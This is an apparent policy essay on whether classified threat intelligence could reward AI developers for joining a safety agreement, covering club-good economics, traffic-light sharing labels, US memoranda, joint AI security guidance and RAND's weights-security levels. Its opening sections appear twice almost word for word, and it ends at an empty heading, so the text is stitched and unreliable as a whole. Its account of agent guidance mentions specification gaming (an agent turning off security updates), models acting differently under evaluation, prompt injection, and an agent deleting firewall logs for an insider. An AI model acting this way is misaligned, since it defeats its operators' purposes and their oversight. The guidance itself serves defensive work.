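# Public security advisories and what stays exclusive in government threat intelligence for AI developers

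## Threat warnings, secrecy and benefits reserved for members

Threat intelligence is information about who attacks computer systems, how, with what tools and against whom, in a form that defenders can use. Government agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) collect a good deal of it by watching foreign spies and hackers. They publish some of what they learn, share some with chosen companies in confidence, and keep the rest secret. Companies that develop advanced AI models have an interest in this information because a thief who copies a model's weights, the long list of numbers learned in training, has in effect stolen the model.

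A government could therefore encourage AI developers to join a safety agreement by promising secret threat warnings only to members. The agreement might require them to let officials test new models or to report accidents promptly. Developers outside the agreement would still have some of the same information, because security agencies also publish guidance and advisories that anyone can read for free.

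### Club goods and the trouble with excluding people from information

The economist James Buchanan supplied the vocabulary for this kind of offer in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). A club good is a benefit that many people can enjoy at once but that the club can withhold from non-members. Economists before him had worked mostly with purely private and purely public goods. Bread is a private good because one person uses it up and the baker can refuse to hand it over. Street lighting is a public good, since it serves any number of passers-by at once and nobody can switch it off for one of them. Buchanan studied the goods in between, using the example of a swimming pool. Families that share a pool split the cost and can all swim until it gets crowded. He made each person's utility depend on the number of sharers as well as the quantity of the good, and derived the best size for the club.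 It should admit members until the saving from splitting the bill with one more family equals the crowding that family adds.

An agency that has written a secret warning for one member firm can send it to twenty at almost no extra cost, and sharing it doesn't make it less useful to any of them. The risk of leaks limits the size of the group, because each additional reader adds a chance that the warning will reach the attackers, who may then change their tools or work out how the agency was watching them.

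Keeping a warning from outsiders is much harder than keeping non-members out of a fenced pool, because a member can repeat a warning in a minute and the agency cannot take it back. Warnings can also spread when employees change firms, or through the cloud providers and security contractors that competing developers share. A member that blocks certain addresses or replaces equipment gives a hint to anybody who is watching. A private security company may detect the same attackers independently and sell its findings to members and outsiders alike, and the agency itself may publish the warning once enough victims are at risk. Exclusion is therefore usually temporary, and much of what a member receives may be lead time, the interval between a private warning to some firms and the public warning to all.

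Kenneth Arrow described a further difficulty in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay for it. A developer considering membership cannot inspect the warnings first, so it has to guess their quality from what the agencies publish and what existing members are willing to tell it.

### Four layers of threat intelligence

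How long a warning stays exclusive, and how much that matters, depends on the kind of warning. The main kinds can be compared to warnings about burglaries on a street.

The most general security advice is to install updates promptly, require a second proof of identity at login, and separate the machines that hold model weights from the ones that read email. A public document in which several agencies recommend such practices, without describing a particular attack, is called joint guidance. Single agencies also issue this kind of advice. In December 2026, the NSA told agencies that work with national security systems to move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The advice was for government bodies, but AI developers could read it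 too. Agencies risk little by publishing general practice because attackers learn little from it.

More specific warnings describe an attacker's habitual methods, much like a warning that burglars in a district pose as meter readers. Security specialists call these methods tactics, techniques and procedures. The NSA described one in its December announcement, which warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once the means exist. Hackers who have trained for years in one way of working do not abandon it quickly, so a description of their methods stays useful for a long time, even after publication. Agencies publish such descriptions in joint advisories, in which several agencies describe a particular threat and how to detect and counter it.

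An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the network address the attacker works from. An indicator written as a rule that a detection system can apply automatically is called a signature. Indicators are precise, and a machine can check millions of them, but they become outdated when attackers change the traces they leave. The security analyst David Bianco's 2013 "Pyramid of Pain" ranks traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change: a file's fingerprint is trivial to change, an address is easy, and habits are hard. Once an agency publishes an indicator, the attacker can read it too, so secrecy matters more for indicators than for general practice or methods.

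The last kind of threat intelligence is a warning to one named firm, for example that hackers have access to one of its servers or that a foreign intelligence service has approached an employee. Such a warning is very valuable to that firm and of little value to anyone else, which makes it close to a private good. I expect any official would also find it the hardest kind to use in bargaining.

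## Threat warnings, secrecy and benefits reserved for members

Threat intelligence is information about who attacks computer systems, how, with what tools and against whom, in a form that defenders can use. Government agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) collect much of it by watching foreign spies and hackers. They publish some of what they learn, share some with chosen companies in confidence, and keep the rest secret. Companies that develop advanced AI models have an interest in this information because a thief who copies a model's weights, the long list of numbers learned in training, has in effect stolen the model.

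A government could therefore encourage AI developers to join a safety agreement by promising secret threat warnings only to those that join. The agreement might require them, for instance, to let officials test new models or to report accidents promptly. Developers outside it would still get some of the information in the secret files, because security agencies also publish guidance and advisories that anyone can read for free.

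### Club goods and the trouble with excluding people from information

*An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), by the economist James Buchanan, supplied the vocabulary for this kind of offer. A club good is a benefit that many people can enjoy at once but from which the club can exclude non-members. Earlier economists had worked mostly with private goods and public goods. Bread is a private good because it is gone once one person eats it, and the baker can refuse to hand it over. Street lighting is a public good because it serves any number of passers-by at once, and nobody can switch it off for just one of them. Buchanan studied the goods in between, using the example of a swimming pool. Families that share a pool split the cost and can all swim until it gets crowded. In his model, each person's utility depends on the number of sharers as well as the quantity of the good. The club reaches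 its best size when the saving from splitting the bill with one more family just equals the harm from the crowding that family adds.

Secret warnings are easy to share among members. An agency that has written a warning for one firm can send it to twenty with almost no extra work, and one firm's reading it does not make it less useful to the others. The risk of leaks limits the size of the group, because each additional reader makes it more likely that the warning will reach the attackers, who may then change their tools or work out how the agency was watching them.

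It is hard to keep a warning from outsiders, because any member can easily repeat it and the agency cannot take it back. Warnings can also spread when employees change firms, or through the cloud providers and security contractors that competing developers share. A member that suddenly blocks certain addresses or replaces a piece of equipment gives a hint to anyone watching. A private security company may detect the same attackers independently and sell its findings to members and outsiders alike, and the agency itself may publish the warning once enough victims are at risk. Outsiders are therefore usually excluded only temporarily, and much of what a member receives may be lead time before the public warning.

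Kenneth Arrow observed in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before having it, and has no reason to pay for it afterward. A developer thinking of joining cannot inspect the warnings first, so it has to guess their quality from what the agencies publish and what existing members are willing to tell it.

### Four layers of threat intelligence

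How long a warning stays exclusive, and how much that matters, depends on the kind of warning. The main kinds can be compared to warnings on a street with a burglary problem.

The most general security advice is to install updates promptly, require a second proof of identity at login, and separate the machines that hold model weights from the ones that read email. A public document in which several agencies recommend such practices, without describing a particular attack, is called joint guidance. Single agencies issue similar advice. In December 2026, CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA told agencies that work with national security systems to move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once. The advice was for government bodies, but AI developers could read it too.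 Agencies lose almost nothing by publishing general practices, since attackers learn little from them.

A more specific kind of warning describes how attackers work, such as a notice that burglars in a district pose as meter readers. Security specialists call an attacker's habitual methods tactics, techniques and procedures. The NSA described one in its December announcement, when it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once the means exist. Hackers do not quickly abandon methods they have practiced for years, so descriptions of those methods stay useful long after publication. Agencies publish them in joint advisories, in which several agencies describe a particular threat and how to detect and counter it.

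An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the network address the attacker works from. An indicator written as a rule that a detection system can apply automatically is called a signature. Indicators are precise, and a machine can check millions of them, but they go out of date. The Pyramid of Pain, published by the security analyst David Bianco in 2013, ranks traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A file's fingerprint is trivial to change, an address is easy, and habits are hard. Once an agency publishes an indicator, the attacker can read it too, so secrecy matters more for indicators than for general practice or methods.

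A government agency may also warn a single firm that hackers have a foothold on one of its servers, or that a foreign intelligence service has approached one of its employees. Such a warning is close to a private good because it is very valuable to the recipient and of little use to anyone else. It is probably also the hardest kind of warning to use as a bargaining chip. The theft of a leading model would hurt the developer's country as well as the developer, and officials who knew about it but stayed silent because the firm had not signed an agreement would struggle to justify their decision.

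### Classification and restricted sharing

US officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Readers need a security clearance and a need to know, and anyone who leaks the material risks prison. Under restricted sharing, which is looser, an agency gives unclassified information only to chosen recipients. Agencies usually label this information using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. TLP:RED confines information to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER allows them to pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, though a stricter variant limits sharing to their own organization. TLP:GREEN allows sharing among security professionals but not in public,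 and TLP:CLEAR has no restrictions. The system relies on trust, and the main penalty for ignoring a label is being cut off from future information.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) wrote a playbook on how members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and foreign counterparts, can voluntarily share information on incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, with restrictions on who receives it.

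No comparable system exists for sharing classified threat information with AI developers. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), an article named after an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, called for a standing center where government and AI companies could exchange such information, a channel it described as "missing today." Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is arguing for a new institution and so has reason to stress the gap, but the practical obstacles she lists are hard to dispute. Clearing private staff is slow, and the cleared group will stay small and include only US citizens, while frontier AI companies employ many people who are not. She expects the center to depend on "tear lines," versions of a secret report rewritten at a lower classification so that more people can read them. That is sensible, but it makes the information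 less exclusive, because a warning that an ordinary engineer may read and act on has already lost most of the detail that made it secret and is close to being publishable.

### What the US government has promised AI developers

The clearest promise to share threat information with AI developers is in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024. According to a White House fact sheet released the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum made competitors' operations against the US AI sector a top-tier priority for intelligence collection. It also directed agencies to give AI developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" to keep their inventions secure.

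The public text is weaker on both counts. Biden told his National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days and recommend improvements. Section 3.2 commits the government to protecting American AI from foreign intelligence threats and, "as necessary," to providing "appropriate Government assistance" outside government. The public text contains no explicit order to brief developers. The firmest instruction about informing them is in section 3.3, where Biden told the Defense Department, the FBI, the NSA and CISA to publish unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities and threats, where appropriate. The order to brief may have been in the memorandum's classified annex. On the public evidence, though, the most definite commitment was to publish guidance that anyone could read, and even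 the fact sheet's stronger promise covered AI developers in general, without requiring them to join anything.

President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum on June 5, 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum refers to the old one as National Security Memorandum-25, a number that Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* matches to Biden's document. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The threats it covers include malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. The partnerships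 "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, and technical support similar to what defense contractors receive.

This wording matters for a membership reward because it makes sharing optional for the agencies, so a developer cannot count on it. It also requires only that a developer be willing, which does not involve accepting any safety commitment. Trump separately ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but he let agency heads make exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. The exception could protect intelligence flowing in either direction between the government and a company. Either way, the drafters expected that officials might want to keep exchanging intelligence with a company whose contracts they would otherwise end, so it seems less likely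 that officials would withhold warnings from a developer merely for staying out of an agreement.

Three days before that memorandum, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This framework is the closest thing in the two June documents to a safety agreement that a developer might join, but the order does not make threat warnings a benefit of joining. The order also provides for a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities, with results going to developers "as appropriate," but those results would not cover the people trying to steal the models.

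The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws. By July it was running under the name Gold Eagle, with the Treasury in charge, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. It collects reports of vulnerabilities that AI tools discover and sets priorities for patching them. Patches are poorly suited to being a members' benefit, since the aim is for every user of the software to install them. In *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), researchers at the Internet Governance Project doubted that such bodies help much. They argued that government-run clearinghouses have failed to deliver timely and usable information, citing the chronic underperformance of AIS, the government's automated system for exchanging indicators. They wrote in June, before Gold Eagle had a record to judge, and were criticizing unclassified feeds. Their argument still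 bears on the value of secret warnings as a reward, because a warning that arrives late is not useful even if it is secret.

Other channels were unfinished or would carry information from developers to the government. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, where companies and agencies would exchange threat information, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that it was still in preparation that February. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms. CISA had no part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The force's planned reporting system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks at the labs, according to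 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On November 12 its leaders were still discussing standards for developers to report incidents and share cybersecurity information. The 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange threat information was then due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

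### Measuring the reward

None of these public documents makes secret warnings conditional on joining a safety agreement, so the value of such an offer has to be estimated from cases in which agencies shared or published comparable material. The offer is worth only what it adds to public information. If members receive a briefing with twelve hostile addresses and a public advisory lists nine of them two weeks later, members gain three unpublished addresses and two weeks' advance notice of the other nine. If the attackers abandoned all twelve within a day, members gain almost nothing.

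For any public release, starting with the guidance on deploying AI systems securely that agencies from several countries published in April 2024, three questions help show what members gain over everyone else. The first is what the release gave the public. This should be answered layer by layer, because a document full of sound general practice may contain no threat indicators at all. The second is how late the information arrived. If the date of a private warning is known, the delay between that warning and publication is the members' lead time. Otherwise the best substitute is the gap between the attackers' first known activity and publication, which can only set an upper limit on the lead time. The third is what the agencies held back. In the long run, a membership offer would have to rest on the classified remainder, which is the useful threat intelligence that is still secret after agencies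 have published everything they can. The evidence is thinnest for this part. Outsiders can see a mention of a classified annex, a later declassification, or an evaluation of firms that once had access, but they can hardly tell whether the remainder is empty or just well kept.

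## The 2024 multinational guidance on deploying AI systems securely

On April 15, 2024, seven government agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, eleven pages of advice on how to run an AI system without letting hackers steal it or tamper with it. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center produced it with CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The United States and these four countries share intelligence closely through the Five Eyes partnership, and together they hold a great deal of secret information about hackers. The agencies labeled the document TLP:CLEAR, which allows unrestricted sharing. If they were willing to publish secret knowledge about threats to AI, some trace of it should appear here.

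### Readers and contents

The agencies wrote the 2024 guidance for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else, on their own premises or in a private cloud, particularly where the threat is high and the system valuable. It applies to a bank that installs a purchased model on its own servers, but not to one whose staff only use a chatbot on a vendor's website. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which a safety agreement would most need to attract, are not the main audience. The guidance refers readers to the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of November 2023 for advice on design and development, and mostly expands that publication's chapters on deployment and operation.

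CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the work on the 2023 guidelines, which cover AI systems from design to daily operation. CISA (2023) addressed them mainly to providers of AI systems of every type, "not just frontier models." Agencies from sixteen other countries endorsed them, and Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir contributed, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*. The leading developers can't have learned much from guidelines they contributed to. Small laboratories probably gained more, since they got the working habits of much bigger security teams for free.

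The 2024 guidance has three parts. In the first, on securing the environment, the agencies treat an AI system like any other software on an organization's network. They want the person responsible for the organization's cybersecurity to be responsible for the AI system as well. The model should run in a sandbox, an isolated area from which malicious code cannot easily spread, and security staff should assume that intruders are already inside the network. The buyer should also require the developer to supply a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how. This makes the frontier developer a source of threat information for the buyer.

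The second part is about protecting the system continuously. An operator should keep a digital fingerprint of every version of the model to detect tampering, and should inspect a model downloaded from elsewhere in a separate zone before bringing it into the rest of the business. It should also log the model's inputs and outputs. The third part, on operation and maintenance, covers access rights, staff training and tests by outside experts. Operators should test a new version of a model fully before switching to it, keep backups that nobody can alter, and delete leftover models and keys so that nobody can recover them.

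### The advice on model weights

Most of this advice would apply to any valuable software. The advice on model weights, which the agencies call "the essence of the AI system," comes closest to a frontier developer's main worry.

The guidance recommends letting only a small set of privileged users reach the weights, under two-person control and two-person integrity. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons and cipher keys. Nobody may handle the protected item alone, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice the other doing something improper. This defends against a dishonest employee, and against an outsider who has stolen one employee's login, because neither can get to the weights without a second person. It does less against an attack on the machines themselves, because servers that answer customers' questions normally load the weights without anybody's approval.

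The agencies also advise operators to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards keys and uses them on request. A thief who copies a disk or backup then can't read the weights without the key, which is stored elsewhere. Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them while the model is running, since an ordinary processor can only calculate with decrypted weights.

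"Deploying AI Systems Securely" recommends "aggressively" isolating the storage of model weights, in a protected vault, in a separate and highly restricted part of the network, or with a hardware security module. Many intruders get in through a route such as an email attachment or an unpatched server, then move from machine to machine until they reach something worth stealing. Isolation blocks that movement. Hardware security modules look impractical for a frontier model, because manufacturers build them to hold cryptographic keys, which are tiny, and the weights of a large model can fill terabytes.

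The guidance also recommends that the interfaces through which other programs use a model return only the data a task requires. This is meant to hinder model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer what is inside it, typically its training data. An interface that returns the probability of every possible next word, as well as the word chosen, gives such an attacker far more information. The agencies also tell operators to watch for users who collect a model's responses in bulk. A rival can use the same responses for distillation, the subject of a September 2026 advisory. Limits on outputs slow both kinds of copying but don't prevent them, because useful answers always reveal something about the model.

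The last measures are physical ones. Operators should switch off communication hardware that the storage machines do not need and protect those machines against "emanation or side channel techniques." Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use and timing vary with the data they process, so a spy with the right equipment can sometimes recover secrets from these traces. This is the only item that reads as if an intelligence agency wrote it, but engineers have discussed the techniques openly for decades.

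The agencies give no quantities, such as how many people should have access to the weights or how fast data should be able to leave the storage zone. They also do not suggest which of these measures an operator with a limited budget should take first.

### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies name no attackers, list no hostile addresses or file fingerprints, and describe no incidents. They refer to "malicious cyber actors" who have a history of stealing sensitive information and may want to put AI systems to harmful use. They mention a few categories of attack, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, and note that very frequent or repetitive inputs may be a sign of an automated attack. The closest they come to presenting a case is citing a consulting firm's blog post titled "Attacking AI? A real-life example!"

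The rest of the bibliography is just as public. Its nineteen entries include earlier guidance from the same agencies, the US government's risk management framework for AI, Google's security framework, an academic preprint, and a software project's GitHub page. The oldest date from 2021.

The guidance gave the public plenty of general practice and methods in outline, but no indicators. The question of how late the information arrived hardly applies, because the agencies were not warning of any particular attack. The text does not show what they held back.

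Secret intelligence may have shaped the guidance without being visible in it. For example, an agency that had caught spies reading radio emissions from a data center might add a line about such emissions to a public document, and outsiders could not tell whether the line came from that discovery or from a textbook. If this happened, the agencies published the remedy but withheld the reason for it. Knowing the reason would help a defender with fifty recommendations and money for ten decide where to start, so a briefing that only ranked the published measures by urgency could be worth having.

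CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* announced the 2024 document as guidance, and the document's own heading is "Joint Cybersecurity Information." People often call documents of this kind advisories, but an advisory would describe a real threat. The terms are easy to confuse because CISA (2026) announced later guidance on AI agents through a mailing list named Cybersecurity Advisories, and law firms such as Alston & Bird (2025) publish their own "advisories" to clients about government guidance. The 2024 guidance gives no reason to think that the agencies had already published their intelligence on attacks against AI, or that little remained for a members' briefing, as a reader misled by the label might conclude.

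### Later documents in the series

The next guidance, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), appeared on May 22, 2025, also under the TLP:CLEAR label. CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took part, and it built on the 2024 guidance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). It covers the data that developers use to train AI models and that operators later feed them. Alston & Bird summarized its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from its training data.

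This filled a gap for frontier developers, since the 2024 guidance deals only briefly with training data. A company that trains on web text depends on thousands of sites it does not control. Someone who buys a lapsed web address can change what the company downloads from it, and might use this to plant false facts or a hidden trigger in the model. Still, the agencies wrote mainly for other readers. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encouraged defense contractors, federal agencies, and the owners of national security systems and critical infrastructure to read the new guidance, and did not mention AI companies.

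Developers got more from the guidance on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and take actions with little supervision. Six agencies from the five countries, this time without the FBI, published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on May 1, 2026. It includes chapters on designing and building agents, both written mainly for developers. The agencies advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, to stop agents from changing their own permissions, and to keep high-risk agents where they cannot write to the logs. They recommend testing for specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. They also advise varying test conditions, because some models behave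 differently when they are being evaluated. This advice is meant for people who build models, though none of it was new to the leading laboratories, whose own researchers had published on several of these problems.

The attacks in this guidance are invented. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, takes over the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. In another, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The scenarios are plausible and useful for training staff, but defenders cannot learn from them whether any criminal or spy has tried these attacks.

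The agencies wrote that threat intelligence for agentic systems "is still evolving," that the best-known public catalogs of AI attacks concentrate on weaknesses in language models, and that industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms. They recommended that security practitioners work with "major AI developers and government organisations" to compile and maintain threat information, and referred readers to CISA's 2025 playbook on voluntary sharing. I would not read too much into this, because officials with extensive classified intelligence could have written the same sentences for the public. But the request for developers' help in collecting intelligence suggests that the companies that run the agents see a large share of the evidence first. Any exclusive intelligence on agents that a government promised these companies would then consist partly of what they and their competitors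 had reported.

On June 22, 2026, the heads of six agencies in the five countries issued a joint statement in much more urgent language. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned that frontier models would change both attack and defense and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They wrote that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. They recommended five actions, which were to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten access controls, and prepare for incidents. They acknowledged that "these actions are not new." Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) described the statement as light on details and mostly a restatement of core advice.

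A frontier developer could do very little with the statement, which is aimed at boards and executives in every industry and was prompted by alarm about the developers' own products. Its most interesting claim is that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations, but the officials gave no evidence for this forecast. They may have relied on secret tests or intercepted communications, or equally on what the laboratories had told them. Reuters linked the warning to concern about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, models whose makers knew their abilities at least as well as any government did. So if the statement does rest on secret evidence, the AI companies probably supplied some of it.

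### RAND's report on model weights

The most detailed public advice on protecting weights came from RAND, a research organization outside government. RAND announced its report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in its newsletter (*One Way to Make AI More Secure*, 2024) on May 30, 2024, six weeks after the guidance on deployment. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government national security personnel who specialized in information security.

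The researchers sorted attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that range from stolen passwords and bribery to an armed break-in. An appendix gives real examples of most of these methods. The researchers asked the experts to estimate, on a scale from one to five, how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker. They used the estimates to derive five security levels, one for each grade of attacker, and listed protective measures for each level.

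The 2024 guidance recommends encryption, two-person access, isolation and protection against emanations without ranking them. RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" assigns these measures to security levels based on the attackers each level should stop. Encryption with properly managed keys belongs to level two, which should stop most opportunistic professionals. Approval by more than one person is added at level three, against criminal syndicates and insiders. Isolated storage and defenses against the simplest emanation attacks belong to level four, against the standard operations of leading state hackers. A company can use these levels to judge roughly which attackers it is ready for.

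RAND's list also covers weaknesses that the guidance does not address. Level four calls for confidential computing, which protects weights in use by keeping data encrypted in memory during processing. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Level four also includes hardware that caps how fast data can leave the storage area. At one million bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to get out, which gives defenders time to notice. The experts were sharply divided over the cap, with some calling it an excellent safeguard with little effect on legitimate work and others calling it both useless and disruptive.

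The agencies may even have learned from RAND. The NSA and its partners wrote that weights "uniquely represent the result of many costly and challenging prerequisites," while RAND wrote that they "uniquely represent the culmination of the different challenging prerequisites," and both then listed computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. RAND had published an interim report in 2023, before the guidance, but the guidance does not cite it. The similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both may have drawn on a common source. RAND had also contributed to the 2023 guidelines, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *UK's NCSC Publishes "The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development"*.

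The RAND report's feasibility scores only roughly summarize expert opinion, most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and not all of them supported every recommendation. Still, the report is better evidence than any of the government documents that some threat intelligence remains classified. RAND's researchers listed an attack method if they found a public example, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. They needed the last rule for a small number of advanced methods that some states use. Many of the national security experts also told them that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, and the experts could not give details, but six government specialists were among those interviewed, and one would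 expect people with access to the files to make such a claim.

The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and ordinary criminals could do and how to stop them, but they disagreed widely about the strongest states. Some thought that level three would be enough against anybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Secret evidence of which advanced attacks states really use could be worth a lot to a developer, who could then spend less on defending against the others. RAND judged that no one could reach level five in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Much of that help would be work on hardware, buildings and staff rather than warnings.

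Advice on good security practice is public, so it has no value as a reward for joining a safety agreement. A company that wants more detail than the agencies give can read RAND's report for free. The 2024 guidance is weak evidence about the value of secret warnings, because the agencies assembled it from public material and disclosed no intelligence by publishing it. It doesn't show which attackers the agencies are watching, or whether they are watching any. Advisories that name attackers are a better test, since some of their content was secret before publication.

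## Routine advisories on state-backed hackers

The United States and its allies regularly publish joint advisories about hackers who work for foreign governments. A typical advisory names the group, describes its methods, and lists the internet addresses and files it has used. Some of this information starts out as secret intelligence.

### From secret report to public advisory

The information in these advisories comes from several sources. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, the FBI searches servers and email accounts under court orders, investigators copy malicious files from victims' machines, and security companies report what they see on their customers' networks. Some of it is much more sensitive than the rest. A malicious file from a hospital's server reveals little about how officials work, because the hackers know they left it there, but publishing an address that the NSA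 found by reading a hacker's messages would alert the hacker that somebody was reading them.

Analysts remove whatever could reveal the source. Suppose an intercepted message shows that a group plans to attack from a certain server next week. The secret report might give the server's address, the date and the name of the person who wrote the message. A public version might give only the address, and officials might hold it back until the server has attacked somebody, so that the address could have come from the victim's logs. Or they might leave out the address and describe only the type of equipment the group breaks into. The agency that collected the information normally has to approve the wording, since it loses the most if the hackers change their habits.

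The drafters also have to coordinate with other agencies. If the FBI is about to seize a group's servers, publishing too early could warn the group. In May 2023, the FBI, the NSA and their partners published a detailed account of Snake, a spying tool of Russia's security service, as the FBI disabled copies of it on American computers. They released the advisory on the Chinese group QTFY in August 2026, on the day the Justice Department announced that it had seized the group's internet domains. Companies also have a say, because a manufacturer may need time to fix a flaw and victims usually want to stay anonymous. When foreign partners join an advisory, every agency has to agree to the text. The August 2025 advisory on the Chinese campaign known as Salt Typhoon carries the names of 23 agencies from 13 countries.

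Release is the quickest step. The agencies post the document under the TLP:CLEAR label, usually with a file of indicators that security software can read, and industry bodies pass it on. WaterISAC sent water utilities *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory Warns of China-Linked Threat Group QTFY Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2026) the day after the advisory came out, and the American Hospital Association shared the advisory with hospitals through its notice *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

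### The rules that push information out

The US government has told its agencies several times to share more. Intelligence Community Directive 209, from 2012, tells them to write tear lines when a wider group of readers needs the substance of a report. Tear lines are the less secret versions of reports that Hersman wants for AI companies. President Barack Obama went further for cyberattacks in Executive Order 13636, from February 2013. He told the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence to make sure that agencies promptly produced unclassified reports of threats to specific targets in the United States, and to set up a process to deliver them to those targets.

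Intelligence agencies also have a duty to warn under a 2015 directive, but it covers only threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. No comparable rule requires them to warn a company that spies are trying to steal its model weights.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015, required officials to set up procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with company staff who hold clearances, and unclassified ones more widely. Lawmakers attached no condition to the classified indicators beyond the clearance and the protection of secrets, which matters for any plan to offer them as a membership reward. The better-known part of the Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat information with the government or each other.

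In early November 2026 the Act was in force, but only until December 11. It originally ran to September 30, 2025. It lapsed during the government shutdown that autumn and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension was part of a stopgap funding bill that the Senate passed on August 8 and the House on September 1, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

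Supporters of the cyber threat-sharing law are trying to extend it through the annual defense bill. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries were asking for an extension through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House had already passed such an extension, in a section that would also require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time, as far as protecting classified information allows. The Senate had not begun debating its version.

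If the Act lapsed again, agencies could still publish advisories, because they do not need a liability shield to release their own information. But they would probably have less to publish, because companies' lawyers might tell security staff to stop sending the government the evidence of attacks that the FBI and CISA rely on to warn other potential victims.

### The QTFY advisory of August 2026

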